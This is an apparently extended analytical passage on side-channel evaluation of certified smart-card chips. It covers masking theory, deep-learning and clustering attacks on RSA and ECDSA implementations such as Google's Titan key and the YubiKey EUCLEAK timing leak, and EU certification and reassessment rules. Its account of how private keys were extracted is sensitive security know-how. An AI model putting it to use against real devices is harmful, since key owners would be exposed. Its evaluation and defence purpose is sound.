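The bound limits the information in the traces, so it applies to templates, neural networks and methods not yet invented. Unlimited profiling can give an attacker a perfect model, but it adds no information to the target's traces. This answers part of the objection by Picek, Heuser and colleagues that an unlimited attacker could in theory break an implementation with one measurement. Where the proof's conditions hold, the designer can prevent such a single-measurement attack by adding shares.

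The first condition is that each share has enough noise. Bronchain tested masking combined with shuffling on a Cortex-M3, another common ARM processor. Shuffling 16 operations should have cut the information about each share by a factor of 16, but the traces revealed the order so clearly that it fell by only 8%. With eight shares, the shuffling would therefore make an attack only about twice as hard, instead of 16⁸ (about four billion) times as hard. For the noise level measured on ANSSI's code, Bronchain estimates that the same masking scheme would need 18 shares to withstand attacks with up to 2⁶⁴ measurements.

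The second condition is that the shares leak independently. Electrical coupling between wires, or brief unintended signals called glitches, can make the leakage depend on several shares at once. If eight shares leak in pairs, they may give only as much protection as four independent shares. In the example with 0.01 bits per share, the number of traces would fall from 10¹⁶ to about 10⁸.

Software can break this condition even when its masking scheme has been proven secure. In *Provable Secure Software Masking in the Real-World*, Beckers, Wouters and colleagues (2022) examined open-source AES programs with first-order masking and recovered keys with first-order attacks, which the masking should have prevented. They also found software bugs and incorrectly set up random number generators. They stress that their work does not attack the theory behind the masking.

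Learned attacks can help evaluators check for dependence between shares. In Bronchain's simulations, a template method that assumed independent shares missed more of the available information as the dependence grew, while a neural network without this assumption still extracted nearly all of it. An evaluator who uses only the template method could therefore overestimate the security of a flawed device, even when the evaluator knows the masks.

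Applying the bound to a real chip also requires a value for I. The perceived information of a network can only underestimate it, which would make the chip look safer than it is. Bronchain and co-workers developed an upper bound, but it needs too much data when the traces contain many relevant points. The proof covers every way of analysing the recorded traces, but a better measuring setup could produce traces that reveal more information.

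### Objections and replies

A backwards evaluation requires detailed documents, cooperation from the developer and samples that give the evaluator more control. Prouff, in *Evaluating the Security of Implementations Against SCA*, describes the evaluator's task as estimating, in as little time as possible, how efficient the most powerful attacks are. Azouaoui and colleagues argue that their approach serves this aim because full access lets the evaluator use simpler tools and rely less on guesswork. At the rate Bronchain reports, collecting the 500,000 profiling traces for ANSSI's code would take about four hours, but studying the code and planning the dissection would take longer, and a laboratory would have to fit this work into its one to three person-months.

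Meeting a worst-case standard could take more resources than testing for it. In a common masking scheme, multiplying two bits that are each split into d shares uses d(d − 1)/2 random bits, or 1 for two shares and 153 for 18. Bronchain accepts that the number of shares needed on cheap processors may be prohibitive, and suggests building security chips with a guaranteed minimum level of noise.

Wu and colleagues object that even evaluators who receive the source code and hardware design would rarely have access to the masks, because the registers that hold them should never be readable from outside. Azouaoui and colleagues reply that software can output its random values during an evaluation without changing the rest of its leakage much, and that the developer can remove this function before selling the product. Their argument is about software and may be harder to apply to a finished hardware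 design.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection, since a developer can show a design to a laboratory under a non-disclosure agreement without publishing it. A developer who doesn't publish loses scrutiny from outsiders, who found the attack on ANSSI's code. Secrecy has some value if a card will be replaced within a few years and reverse-engineering it would take most of that time. But once one attacker succeeds and shares the result, every copy loses this protection.

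The most serious objection is that a worst-case rating could fail a product because of an attacker who doesn't exist. Common Criteria is meant to measure the effort of real attackers, few of whom will ever have a training device that reveals its masks. However, a backwards evaluation doesn't have to use the worst case as the pass mark. Suppose two cards both withstand a realistic attacker with 100,000 traces, but the worst-case attack needs 50,000 traces on one and 60 on the other. Both could receive the same rating today, although the second card depends far more on attackers not obtaining its design or a suitable training device. This difference matters to a buyer who needs the card to stay secure for ten years.

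Standaert and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers would study the building blocks of a product, such as a masked AES, under worst-case conditions, and certifiers would check that the blocks remain secure when a manufacturer combines them. They leave open how this division would work in practice.

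## Attacks on certified products

Outsiders have broken security chips without design documents, known masks or help from the manufacturer. NinjaLab, a security company, extracted a private key from Google's Titan security key in 2020 and from a YubiKey, another login device, in 2024. Both devices contained chips from families that had passed Common Criteria evaluations. Evaluators had earlier used neural networks to attack protected RSA software on a certified chip. The three cases differ in what the certificates covered, why the attack succeeded and how much machine learning contributed.

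### Protected RSA on a certified chip

*Deep Learning to Evaluate Secure RSA Implementations* (Carbone, Conin et al., 2019) follows the steps of a laboratory evaluation, from the first measurements to the attack. Three expert teams took part, including staff of Thales's evaluation laboratory. ANSSI had set the target as a challenge for industrial partners. The attack is still one of the few published that use deep learning against public-key software with real countermeasures.

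The software performed 1,024-bit RSA operations and blinded the message, modulus and exponent with fresh 64-bit random numbers in every run. It carried out a squaring and a multiplication for each bit of the exponent, even when it didn't need the multiplication, so the sequence of operations never depended on the key. Because the exponent changed in every run, the teams had to read nearly all of its 1,088 bits from a single trace. They could then use the blinded exponent as the key.

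The program had two weaknesses. It kept its results in several areas of memory, and the order in which it used them depended on the exponent. It also discarded the product it had just computed when an exponent bit was 0, so the next squaring used the same input as the multiplication before it. An attacker who can tell whether two consecutive operations share an input can therefore learn the bit.

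For the first weakness, one team measured the power consumption of three cards. They trained on one card, checked the training on the second and attacked the third. The table gives each method's best result and the resulting number of errors in one exponent.

| Method | Bits read correctly | Wrong bits out of 1,088 |
|---|---|---|
| Template attack | 83.4% | 181 |
| Random forest | 93.1% | 75 |
| Support vector machine | 97.1% | 32 |
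| Fully connected network | 98.4% | 18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.7% | 14 |
| Boosted decision trees | 98.7% | 14 |
| Convolutional network | 99.3% | 8 |

Eight errors in unknown positions are still too many for a quick search. A known correction method can remove them if the attacker repeats the attack on 15 runs, each with different blinding.

The convolutional network did best, but two much simpler learning methods came within a percentage point of it. Carbone and colleagues consider 97% enough for a realistic chance of recovering the whole exponent, and every method in the table except the template attack and the random forest reached it. An evaluator could probably have broken this target without deep learning. However, the comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage because every method received the same nine points from each trace.

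In the electromagnetic attacks, the networks received far more of each trace. After training on three cards, a combination of convolutional networks read 99.91% of bits correctly on a fourth, a rate of about one error per exponent. Skipping most of the trace alignment lowered accuracy only to 97.7%. The recordings covered seven exponent bits per run, so these figures describe accuracy per bit, not recovery of a complete key.

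To exploit the second weakness, a team trained 34 networks, each to read one bit of an operation's input. The networks were right 95% of the time on average. Two readings of the same bit therefore match with a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so the readings for two operations that share an input should match on about 31 of the 34 bits, compared with about 17 for unrelated inputs. The team set the threshold at 26 matching bits and recovered exponent bits with a success rate close to 100%.

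The chip had an EAL4+ certificate from an Asian scheme outside SOG-IS, the agreement under which European certification bodies recognise one another's certificates. EAL4+ alone does not indicate the AVA_VAN level. The RSA software was not certified. The company CryptoExperts wrote it for the challenge and deliberately left out protection against both kinds of attack. Certified co-processors come with instructions for secure use, but the teams could not check whether the software followed them because they had no access to its code.

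Carbone and colleagues note that a co-processor certified at this level usually leaks much less than this one did. They expect the attack to be harder on chips certified under SOG-IS, especially if the software follows the chip maker's instructions. The teams also knew the exponents and masks on their training cards. The study is good evidence that deep-learning attacks on RSA can carry over from one card to another, but its target was a certified component running uncertified software.

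### Google's Titan key

The Titan key is a small device that confirms a user's identity at login by signing a challenge with an ECDSA private key. It generates a key pair for each online account and keeps the private key inside a security chip. Anyone who extracts the private key can build a clone that works for that account.

Lomne and Roche (2021) trace the project behind *A Side Journey to Titan* to a 2018 conference talk where Elie Bursztein of Google promoted side-channel methods based on machine learning. They asked whether Google had tried these methods on its own new product and got no clear answer, but Bursztein handed out samples and they took one.

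Nobody, including the owner, can choose or read the private keys in a Titan, so the device was of little use for studying the leak. Lomne and Roche noticed that its chip, the NXP A700X, closely resembled the chips in a range of programmable smart cards that cost about €20 each. One of these cards, a sibling product in ENISA's terms, used the same cryptographic library and let them choose the keys. They found that the card's electromagnetic signal depended slightly on the new secret number used for each signature. They recovered the card's key from 4,000 signatures, then repeated the attack on the Titan with 6,000, which took about six hours to record.

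Machine learning played a modest part in this. An *unsupervised* method, which needs no labelled examples, sorted pieces of the recordings into two groups by similarity. One group consisted mostly of pieces in which a certain secret bit was 0. On the practice card, this was true of 92.7% of the pieces in that group, and of 99% of those assigned with the highest confidence. The method fits two Gaussian distributions to the data, so it is closer to a template attack than to a neural network. Lomne and Roche also used the practice card's known keys to find which parts of the signal to examine.

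Most of the recovered bits were useless on their own because the mathematical method for computing the private key from partial knowledge of the secret numbers needed several known bits in a row. Only 156 of the 6,000 Titan signatures met this requirement, and seven of those contained mistakes. The program therefore tried random sets of 80 signatures and found the key after a few dozen attempts.

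This step depended on a mathematical refinement that, as far as Lomne and Roche knew, nobody had applied to the problem before. In simulations with 80 error-free signatures, the method succeeded about half the time with the refinement and never without it. The refinement thus contributed at least as much to the attack as machine learning did.

The measuring equipment and computer cost about €10,000. An attacker would need the victim's password and about ten hours with the device, and would have to open it to expose the chip. Lomne and Roche did not find a way to open the case without damaging it. The device counts its logins, so a website that checks the count can detect a clone once both devices are in use. Lomne and Roche still advised people to keep using the device because it protects against phishing, a far more common threat than a laboratory attack.

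The researchers scored their own attack under the Common Criteria rules. They gave it 16 points for creating the attack, which took more than four months, experts in several fields and specialized equipment, and 11 points for repeating it. The total of 27 is in the Moderate band, and a product with that score would fail at AVA_VAN.5. They gave no points for the practice card. Under ENISA's current rules, using a sibling product that nobody had publicly identified as a substitute could add 2 points, but the product would still fail with a total of 29.

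By 2021, no certificate for this family of chips was in force. The most recent one that Lomne and Roche could find dated from 2015, three years before Google began selling the key. NXP confirmed that every version of the library up to 2.9 was vulnerable on these chips. To NinjaLab's knowledge, the attack does not affect the two newer generations, which had recent certificates.

### EUCLEAK

Three years later, the same company published *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), an attack on chips whose certificates were still valid. It targeted the YubiKey 5, whose security chip and cryptographic library came from Infineon, one of the biggest makers of such chips.

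The leak lies in one of the last steps of an ECDSA signature. The chip picks a fresh secret number k, derives a public value r from it and computes:

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

Here h is a digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. The values r, s and h are also public, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d. EUCLEAK recovers all of k from one signature, while Google's automated attack and the Titan attack both needed partial knowledge of k from dozens of signatures.

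Infineon's library computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainder. The number of divisions depends on the input. Inverting 7 modulo 40 takes four divisions (40 by 7, 7 by 5, 5 by 2 and 2 by 1), while inverting 13 takes two (40 by 13 and 13 by 1). In Infineon's version, the time each division took also depended on the numbers involved. An observer who can time each division therefore learns a lot about the input.

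As a countermeasure, the library multiplied k by a random mask before the inversion and removed the mask afterwards, so the timing revealed only the masked number. But the mask was just 32 bits long, so a computer can try every possible value. A mask as long as k would have stopped the attack.

The paper describes no machine learning. Roche bought a programmable card with a similar Infineon chip, ran operations on it with known inputs and recorded a reference signal for each timing pattern. A program then grouped similar pieces of the YubiKey's signal, and Roche matched the groups to the references by eye, which took almost 24 hours. A trained classifier could plausibly do this sorting, and Roche expects that some engineering work would cut the whole analysis to under an hour. However, the hardest part was working out how Infineon's division routine behaved. The project ran for two years,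 with long pauses, and the first version of the attack failed because the leak Roche had found by then gave too little information.

The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but was confident a cheaper one would have been enough. Recording 200 signatures took about five minutes. Six suited the attack, and five of those revealed the key. Roche estimates an attacker would need the device for less than an hour, including opening and closing it. This assumes the attacker has a reliable way to repackage the device, which Roche did not develop. The attacker has to make a separate recording for every account.

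Roche demonstrated the full attack on the YubiKey and the programmable card. The same timing differences appeared on a newer Infineon chip, and the number of steps matched on a TPM, a chip that protects a computer's start-up. Roche concluded from this that every Infineon security chip using the company's library was probably vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this.

Roche counted about 80 evaluations of the affected chips and library since 2010, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. One laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all of them. They are much weaker evidence of security than 80 independent evaluations would be, because the products are closely related and evaluators who have already accepted a piece of code have little reason to re-examine it from scratch.

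### How companies and certification bodies responded

On 19 April 2024, Roche notified Infineon, the German and French certification bodies, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey. Yubico acknowledged within a week that every YubiKey 5 was affected. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and it released the new firmware, version 5.7, on 6 May. Owners of older keys can't install it, because a YubiKey's firmware is fixed when it leaves the factory. Yubico published a security advisory on 3 September, the day Roche's paper appeared.

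Infineon told Roche in July that it had a working patch that lengthened the mask to the size of k. It offered a patched chip for testing, but Roche declined because an outsider without the source code could hardly confirm that the fix worked as Infineon described. When the attack became public, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, as far as NinjaLab knew. Most products already in use cannot receive an update to the library, so they stay vulnerable until replaced.

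BSI and ANSSI met Roche to discuss the technical details. A certificate dated 3 July 2024, two months before publication, covered one of the older chips but excluded all the cryptographic libraries. BSI published a statement in German on 9 September. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), the slides of a talk given in March 2025, lists new versions of the library for every affected family except the oldest, along with new certificates. It also notes that Infineon had still made no public statement.

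NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack in late 2024 at a client's request. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that the company's hardware team succeeded in two weeks with equipment made in its own laboratory. This independently confirms the original result and shows how much work publishing an attack saves others.

A rough, unofficial score shows how much effort the paper saves later attackers. If Roche's work took more than four months in total, creating the attack would score 6 points for time, 5 for expertise, 3 for equipment and 2 for the sibling card. Repeating it in under a day would add 11 if it still took an expert, for a total of 27. A team that started from the paper and needed two weeks would score only 3 for time and nothing for the card, for a total of 22. The chip would have failed AVA_VAN.5 with either total.

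### Causes of the three breaks

| | RSA study | Titan | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate at the time | Chip only, from an Asian scheme | None in force, last one found from 2015 | In force, up to AVA_VAN.5 |
| Main cause | Uncertified software lacked two protections | Old certificate, newer mathematics | Evaluations missed the leak |
| Role of learning | Neural networks, with simpler methods close behind | Clustering without labels | None |
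| Recordings of the target | 15 operations for the power attack | 6,000 signatures | About 40 signatures per success |
| Time with the target | Not a constraint | About ten hours | Under an hour |

EUCLEAK is the clearest example of a testing failure. The library was part of the certified product, and secret-dependent timing has been a known danger since Kocher's 1996 paper. The attack seems to require no technique invented after 2010, when the first of these evaluations took place, and trying every 32-bit mask was already practical then.

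Limited testing time only partly excuses the laboratories. Roche needed two years largely because the design was secret, but evaluators have the source code, as Roche points out, and could have read the choice of algorithm and the length of the mask from it. They may have overlooked the varying timing, or they may have noticed it and trusted the mask. The public evidence doesn't show which happened, but the first would call for better measurements and the second for a more careful analysis of countermeasures.

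The Titan case is harder to classify. The leak must have been present when laboratories evaluated the chips, so a more thorough test might have found it. But the complete attack relied on mathematical methods that improved after the last certificate was issued, and nobody had promised that the chip would resist attacks discovered years later. The weak point was the decision to use an ageing chip in a new security product.

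The failure in the RSA study was outside the scope of any certificate. A product built from the chip and the software would have needed its own evaluation, in which a laboratory should have looked for both weaknesses.

None of the three breaks clearly became possible because of learning. The RSA study comes closest, but simpler learning methods did almost as well on the same points. Roche names two other important breaks of evaluated chips, ROCA and TPM-Fail. ROCA exploited badly generated RSA keys, TPM-Fail exploited timing, and neither needed a neural network.

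These cases leave open whether anyone publicly broke a certified product with supervised deep learning in 2025 or 2026. Such a break would be striking enough that a researcher would have good reason to publish it once the manufacturer had had time to respond. The lack of an example among the best-known cases is therefore some evidence that learned attacks have not yet overtaken other methods against certified chips. This evidence is weak because the public record is so selective.

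### Limits of the public record

Evaluation laboratories report to the certification body and the developer, not to the public. If a laboratory breaks a product with a neural network, the developer can fix the product before certification, and outsiders may never hear about it. Public attacks on certified products are the ones that laboratories failed to prevent. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without also knowing how many leaks the laboratories caught.

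The RSA study gives a rare view of attack work at a licensed laboratory. It could be published because the target was a challenge and not a customer's product. It shows that people at such a laboratory could mount strong learned attacks by 2019, and laboratories may well have used these attacks on commercial chips since then. If so, some products vulnerable to them never reached the market in that form. Learned attacks would then look less important in public than they are in practice, and it would also mean that certification was working.

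The choice of targets adds another bias. A login key is cheap, legal to buy and take apart, and will sign thousands of challenges, whereas a bank card limits the number of operations. Infineon's chips are also common in electronic passports, some of which use the kind of computation that EUCLEAK exploits. Roche did not test any passports, explaining that a small independent company can't easily attack products that matter to governments, even as a demonstration. The absence of published attacks on passports and bank cards is therefore weak evidence that they would resist one.

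Two of the three cases also come from a single company. The second, EUCLEAK, nearly went unpublished because Roche gave up on it in the summer of 2023, after the first version failed, and returned to it only early the next year. Researchers who give up for good seldom write a paper about it, so the record leaves out both the products that withstood a serious attempt and those that a little more work would have broken.

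Researchers also tend to use the simplest method that works. Roche matched traces by eye because that was the quickest way to show once that the attack worked, but a criminal who wanted to clone many keys would have more reason to automate the matching. Criminals and intelligence agencies also have no reason to publish their successes. So the small role of neural networks in these public breaks is better evidence of what researchers needed for a demonstration than of what a determined attacker could do with them.

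## How certificates and guidance keep up with new attacks

Even a laboratory that finds every known leak can vouch for a product only as of the day of the test. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose team matched publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to certified products. About six in ten of those vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The figure excludes smart cards, whose share could be quite different, but their makers have the same problem because the chips stay in use for years while researchers keep publishing new attacks.

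### Validity and reassessment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, which created EUCC, limits a certificate to five years unless the national cybersecurity authority approves a longer period. Within that limit, the certification body chooses a period that suits the product. The manufacturer must follow news of vulnerabilities while the certificate lasts. ENISA publishes whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired, so a buyer can check before ordering.

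A manufacturer can request a review when the certificate has less than nine months left, when the product changes, or when it wants to reconfirm that the product resists current attacks. If the product is unchanged but the attacks have improved, the review is a *reassessment*. The laboratory that did the original evaluation updates the vulnerability analysis, reuses earlier results that still apply, and collects new evidence about the development environment.

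*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, an amendment from December 2025, sets out the possible outcomes. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope, such as one that excludes a broken cryptographic library.

Using the same laboratory saves time, but as EUCLEAK showed, a laboratory can miss the same flaw in one evaluation after another.

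The manufacturer also has little commercial reason to request an early test, because it could lose its certificate. The certification body can start a review itself if it has good reason, and national authorities must sample at least 4% of certificates every year. Each sampled product goes through the reassessment procedure. Authorities choose the sample by risk, so one worried about a new learned attack could pick the products most exposed to it. If they chose 4% at random each year, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being selected over five years.

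### When someone finds a new leak

A manufacturer that learns of a possible vulnerability has to record it and analyse its impact, where applicable by calculating the attack potential. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for the analysis, only a time appropriate to how serious and exploitable the flaw is. The result depends on the certificate's AVA_VAN level:

| Result of the analysis | Consequence for the certificate |
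|---|---|
| The attack takes more effort than the level covers | It stands, and the manufacturer keeps monitoring the flaw |
| The attack is within the level, and a fix is possible | The manufacturer proposes a fix, and the certification body reviews the certificate |
| The attack is within the level, and no fix is possible | The certification body withdraws it |

A flaw can move down this table without any change to the chip. Suppose a new learned attack on an AVA_VAN.5 card scores 33 points. The certificate stands because the threshold is 31. If somebody then publishes a tool that lowers the score to 28, the manufacturer has to report the flaw to the certification body and either fix it or lose the certificate. Automation can therefore affect a certificate, but only if somebody recalculates the score.

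The 2025 amendment classes a change that removes an exploitable vulnerability as *major*, so the laboratory must re-evaluate the product. A *minor* change, which does not weaken the certificate's assurance, needs only a maintenance report. Waiting for a re-evaluation could leave users exposed, so a manufacturer may have its update procedure certified along with the product. If a confirmed vulnerability has critical effects, the manufacturer can then release a patch before the laboratory has finished checking it, but must submit it to the laboratory within five working days.

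The certification body can also suspend a certificate while it waits for a fix. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend it to a year in total. The manufacturer has to tell purchasers and the public, but may withhold details that would create a security risk.

Suspending a certificate can conflict with keeping an attack secret until a fix is ready. A suspension warns buyers, but attackers also learn from it which product to examine. EUCLEAK stayed secret for 137 days after Roche reported it, more than three times the length of a standard suspension.

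### Adding an attack without a new standard

The best argument for Common Criteria is that laboratories can use a new attack without waiting for a new standard. Once the JHAS working group accepts a method, certification bodies can expect laboratories to use it in the next evaluation. ISO/IEC 17825, by contrast, specifies fixed tests and went eight years without a new edition.

The elliptic-curve guide by Killmann and colleagues tells evaluators to keep up with new attacks. Under EUCC, a laboratory may work on certificates at the "high" level (AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5) only if it can test resistance to state-of-the-art attacks by skilled and well-resourced attackers. At least every five years, experts from certification bodies in other member states review each body that issues these certificates. For smart cards, they also visit its laboratories and interview the evaluators about specific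 attack methods.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Staff at BSI, Germany's certification body, won contests with learned attacks in 2018 and 2020. People from a licensed laboratory helped break protected RSA with neural networks in 2019. Both organizations had these skills years before the earliest public guidance on learned attacks that can be dated with confidence.

A laboratory may have the skills to run new attacks but not use them in every evaluation, and outsiders cannot check because the list of attacks is confidential. Good laboratories may be well ahead of the written rules, so the age of those rules matters more for laboratories that do only what is required.

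### From the first learned attacks to written guidance

*A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* dates the use of deep learning in side-channel analysis to 2016. BSI responded with *Guidelines for Evaluating Machine-Learning based Side-Channel Attack Resistance*, which Karayalçin and colleagues date to February 2024. BSI says these guidelines are part of AIS 46, a set of guidance on evaluating cryptography. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) describe AIS 46 as test guidance that BSI defines in addition to the Common Criteria.

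According to BSI's brief public summary, the guide covers machine-learning methods in side-channel analysis and "will also serve as a basis" for evaluating implementations in future. A companion document, written during the same revision, explains the general concepts and best practices. BSI says its RSA and elliptic-curve guides contain minimum requirements but doesn't describe the machine-learning guide that way, so it may be closer to advice than to a checklist.

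It is unclear whether laboratories have to follow the guide. BSI's page on side channels lists it as part of AIS 46, but the official list, BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)*, includes only three guides under AIS 46, none of them about machine learning. The official list may be out of date, because it still cites version 2.9 of the attack-potential rules, from 2013, although it also cites a document from September 2024.

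In evaluations for EUCC certificates, laboratories have to apply the supporting documents listed in the regulation's first annex. The BSI guide isn't among them, so EUCC does not make it binding. National schemes for products that EUCC covers stopped applying in February 2025, except to evaluations already under way, but BSI can still expect laboratories to use the guide in evaluations it oversees.

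The attack-potential document is binding and covers learned attacks, though it is hard to say exactly when they were added. The 2013 edition came out three years before the first deep-learning attacks, and ENISA's February 2025 text describes them explicitly. ENISA lists only two changes from the 2023 version, a clarification about access to critical+ information and a reference to a new document on composite products. The passage on learned attacks was therefore probably already in the 2023 version, and in version 3.2 of the smart-card industry's rules, from which ENISA took it.

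| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Researchers begin to publish deep-learning attacks |
| 2018 | A BSI team wins two parts of a contest with a learned attack |
| 2019 | Staff of an evaluation laboratory help publish a learned attack on protected RSA |
| Mid-2023 or earlier | Learned attacks probably enter the public attack-potential document |
| February 2024 | BSI issues its machine-learning guide |
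| February 2025 | ENISA's version 2 describes learned attacks |
| December 2025 | Version 2 becomes binding |

Learned attacks thus probably took up to seven years to appear in the public attack-potential document, and they took about eight to appear in BSI's guide. Manufacturers could have designed, certified and replaced a whole generation of cards in that time. The laboratories' confidential list may have included the method much earlier, so these delays don't show that laboratories ignored learned attacks in the meantime.

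Even small revisions take a long time. The few changes in version 2 became binding 22 months after the industry document it follows, which dates from February 2024. ENISA says version 2 applies from 16 December 2025, but the amendment that made it binding entered into force on 29 December. The amendment covers only evaluations and reassessments that begin on or after that date.

Laboratories may finish earlier work under the old version. A certificate issued in the summer of 2026 could therefore be based on the 2023 rules and remain valid until 2031. The delay matters little this time because the two versions are similar, but a large change to the scoring tables would reach products just as slowly.

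### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act is a European Union law on the security of products with digital elements, which include smart cards and *secure elements*, the protected chips in devices such as phones. A secure element consists of the chip itself, the software environment on it and at least one application. European standards bodies are writing detailed requirements for these products. CEN/CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a set of slides from October 2025, describes three ways for the maker of an application on a secure element to comply:

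| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment under the new European standard | Least effort and shortest time | The standard is still a draft |
| EUCC certificate | No additional assessment for whatever the certificate covers | Takes longer, and the certificate may not cover everything |
| The manufacturer's own process | Freedom to choose the method | Most effort, and unpredictable timing |

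On every route, an independent body has to assess the application at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The one known exception allows AVA_VAN.3 for Basic Access Control, a protocol for reading electronic passports. Under EUCC, AVA_VAN.3 also counts as "high", so a buyer can't tell from that word alone whether the laboratory considered the strongest attackers. The EUCC label also has to show the AVA_VAN level.

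The slides also propose three risk profiles, based on how capable the likely attackers are and how much harm they could do. A product gets the highest profile if an attack could threaten people's safety, or if it could do substantial harm and the likely attackers have high attack potential. It gets the lowest profile only if the harm is limited and the attackers have moderate potential.

CEN's January 2026 draft standard, *Cybersecurity requirements for smartcards or similar devices, including secure elements*, links such profiles to AVA_VAN levels 3 to 5. It covers only the application, and a separate draft covers the underlying platform. The public consultation closed in April 2026, and CEN expects to publish the standard in September 2027, so the details may still change.

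The act applies to the full product throughout its life, but an EUCC evaluation may cover only part of the product. For example, a certificate might cover a chip and its cryptographic library but not the application that calls the library. To use the certificate to claim that the product complies, the manufacturer has to identify what is missing and cover it in a new or updated security target or protection profile. This requirement should help with cases like the uncertified RSA software that researchers broke in 2019.

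According to the slides, manufacturers would also have to test the application regularly until the end of its life. EUCC imposes no general duty to repeat the laboratory's attacks, so regular testing could catch learned attacks that appear between certification and expiry. The benefit would depend on the tests, and the slides neither set an interval nor mention learned attacks. A manufacturer that repeated the same measurements every year would learn little about new methods.

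### Cards that nobody can patch

All of this works best for products that can be updated. According to CEN/CENELEC's slides, updating the software on a smart card in use is not always practical, and the established practice is to replace the card. A phone with the same flaw in its secure element might install a fix automatically.

When a certification body withdraws the certificate for a flawed card, the manufacturer has to stop advertising the card as certified. This protects future buyers, but the cards already in people's wallets still work and still leak. A certificate covers a stated version of a product, so the corrected version gets a new certificate. Even a successful fix may not help people who have the old cards, which remain unchanged.

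Some documents are valid for longer than any chip certificate. Suppose a government buys chips in the fourth year of a five-year certificate and puts them into ten-year passports. The passports will still be in use about nine years after the certificate expires, and nobody has to reassess the chip in the meantime unless someone reports a flaw or the government's contract requires it.

After a certificate is withdrawn, the manufacturer must register any vulnerability that is "publicly known and remediated". Read literally, this leaves out flaws that nobody can fix, even though owners most need to know about these flaws and they are one of the reasons for withdrawing a certificate.

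The Cyber Resilience Act would accept replacing a product as a way to deal with a vulnerability. According to the slides, security updates must be free, but this may not cover the cost of a new card. A bank that replaces its cards every few years can afford this more easily than a government with tens of millions of passports in circulation. When products can't be patched, the schemes' ability to add new attacks quickly therefore mostly benefits the next generation of products.

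### Cards built on an older chip certificate

Most smart cards combine parts from several companies. One company has the chip certified, and another adds an operating system or application and has the combination certified as a *composite product*. The laboratory evaluating the combination receives the relevant information from the laboratory that evaluated the chip, so it can concentrate on the new software and how it uses the chip without repeating all the earlier work.

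This saves a lot of duplicated testing, but a card's certificate can outlast the certificate of the chip inside it. Suppose a chip gets a five-year certificate in 2026, and a card that uses it gets its own five-year certificate in 2030. The card's certificate is valid until 2035, four years after the chip's expires. If a bank issues one of these cards in 2035 and replaces it five years later, the card is still in use 14 years after the original chip tests.

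The second laboratory can reduce this problem by measuring the chip again in 2030 with newer methods. The EUCC regulation sets no maximum age for reused results, but supporting documents can be stricter. The 2025 amendment lists two documents on composite evaluation, and BSI's list includes a note on how the validity of smart-card chip tests depends on the test date. Whether the card's evaluation would catch a new learned attack on the chip therefore depends on these documents and on how much testing the second laboratory chooses to repeat.

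If a possible flaw in the chip affects composite products, the chip maker has to inform the companies whose certificates depend on the chip's certificate. Each company then has to do its own impact analysis. Withdrawing the chip's certificate does not automatically withdraw theirs, which makes sense because the software on a card may add enough protection to stop the attack.

But that protection may depend on the chip. Masking needs noise, for example, and the card maker may have relied on an estimate of the chip's noise that evaluators made years earlier. A better neural network or measuring setup could make that estimate too optimistic for every card that uses the chip. The duty to pass on warnings helps only if the chip maker recognises that a published attack on another product also applies to its own.

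### Post-quantum implementations

New algorithms are also hard to evaluate, because a laboratory can only try known attacks. Researchers have been attacking RSA implementations since 1996, but BSI knows of few or no results on machine-learning attacks against implementations of post-quantum algorithms. The algorithm-specific guides that BSI lists cover RSA, elliptic curves and other older methods, but not post-quantum algorithms.

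Ledger Donjon's attack on ML-KEM targeted a small multiplication routine in the official reference code. The article describes this routine as the basis of every version of the algorithm, so a leak there could affect many products at once. Evaluators who study it thoroughly can also apply what they learn to all of those products. The attacked code was unprotected, so the attack is not evidence that a certified product would fail, but manufacturers now have to protect ML-KEM with countermeasures that few people have tested.

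A high score is weaker evidence of security for a post-quantum card, which might reach 31 points because it is strong or because nobody has yet found the easy attack. Learned attacks may help laboratories because they don't need a leakage model specified in advance. Laboratories must still choose which intermediate values to attack, however, and experience with AES is only partly useful for that.

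Under EUCC, the certification body already sets the period of validity to suit the product, so as a precaution it could give a new post-quantum card two years instead of five. The manufacturer would then need a new vulnerability analysis sooner to keep selling the card as certified. This would cost more and wouldn't help with cards already sold, but it would limit how many cards reach the market based on a short testing record.
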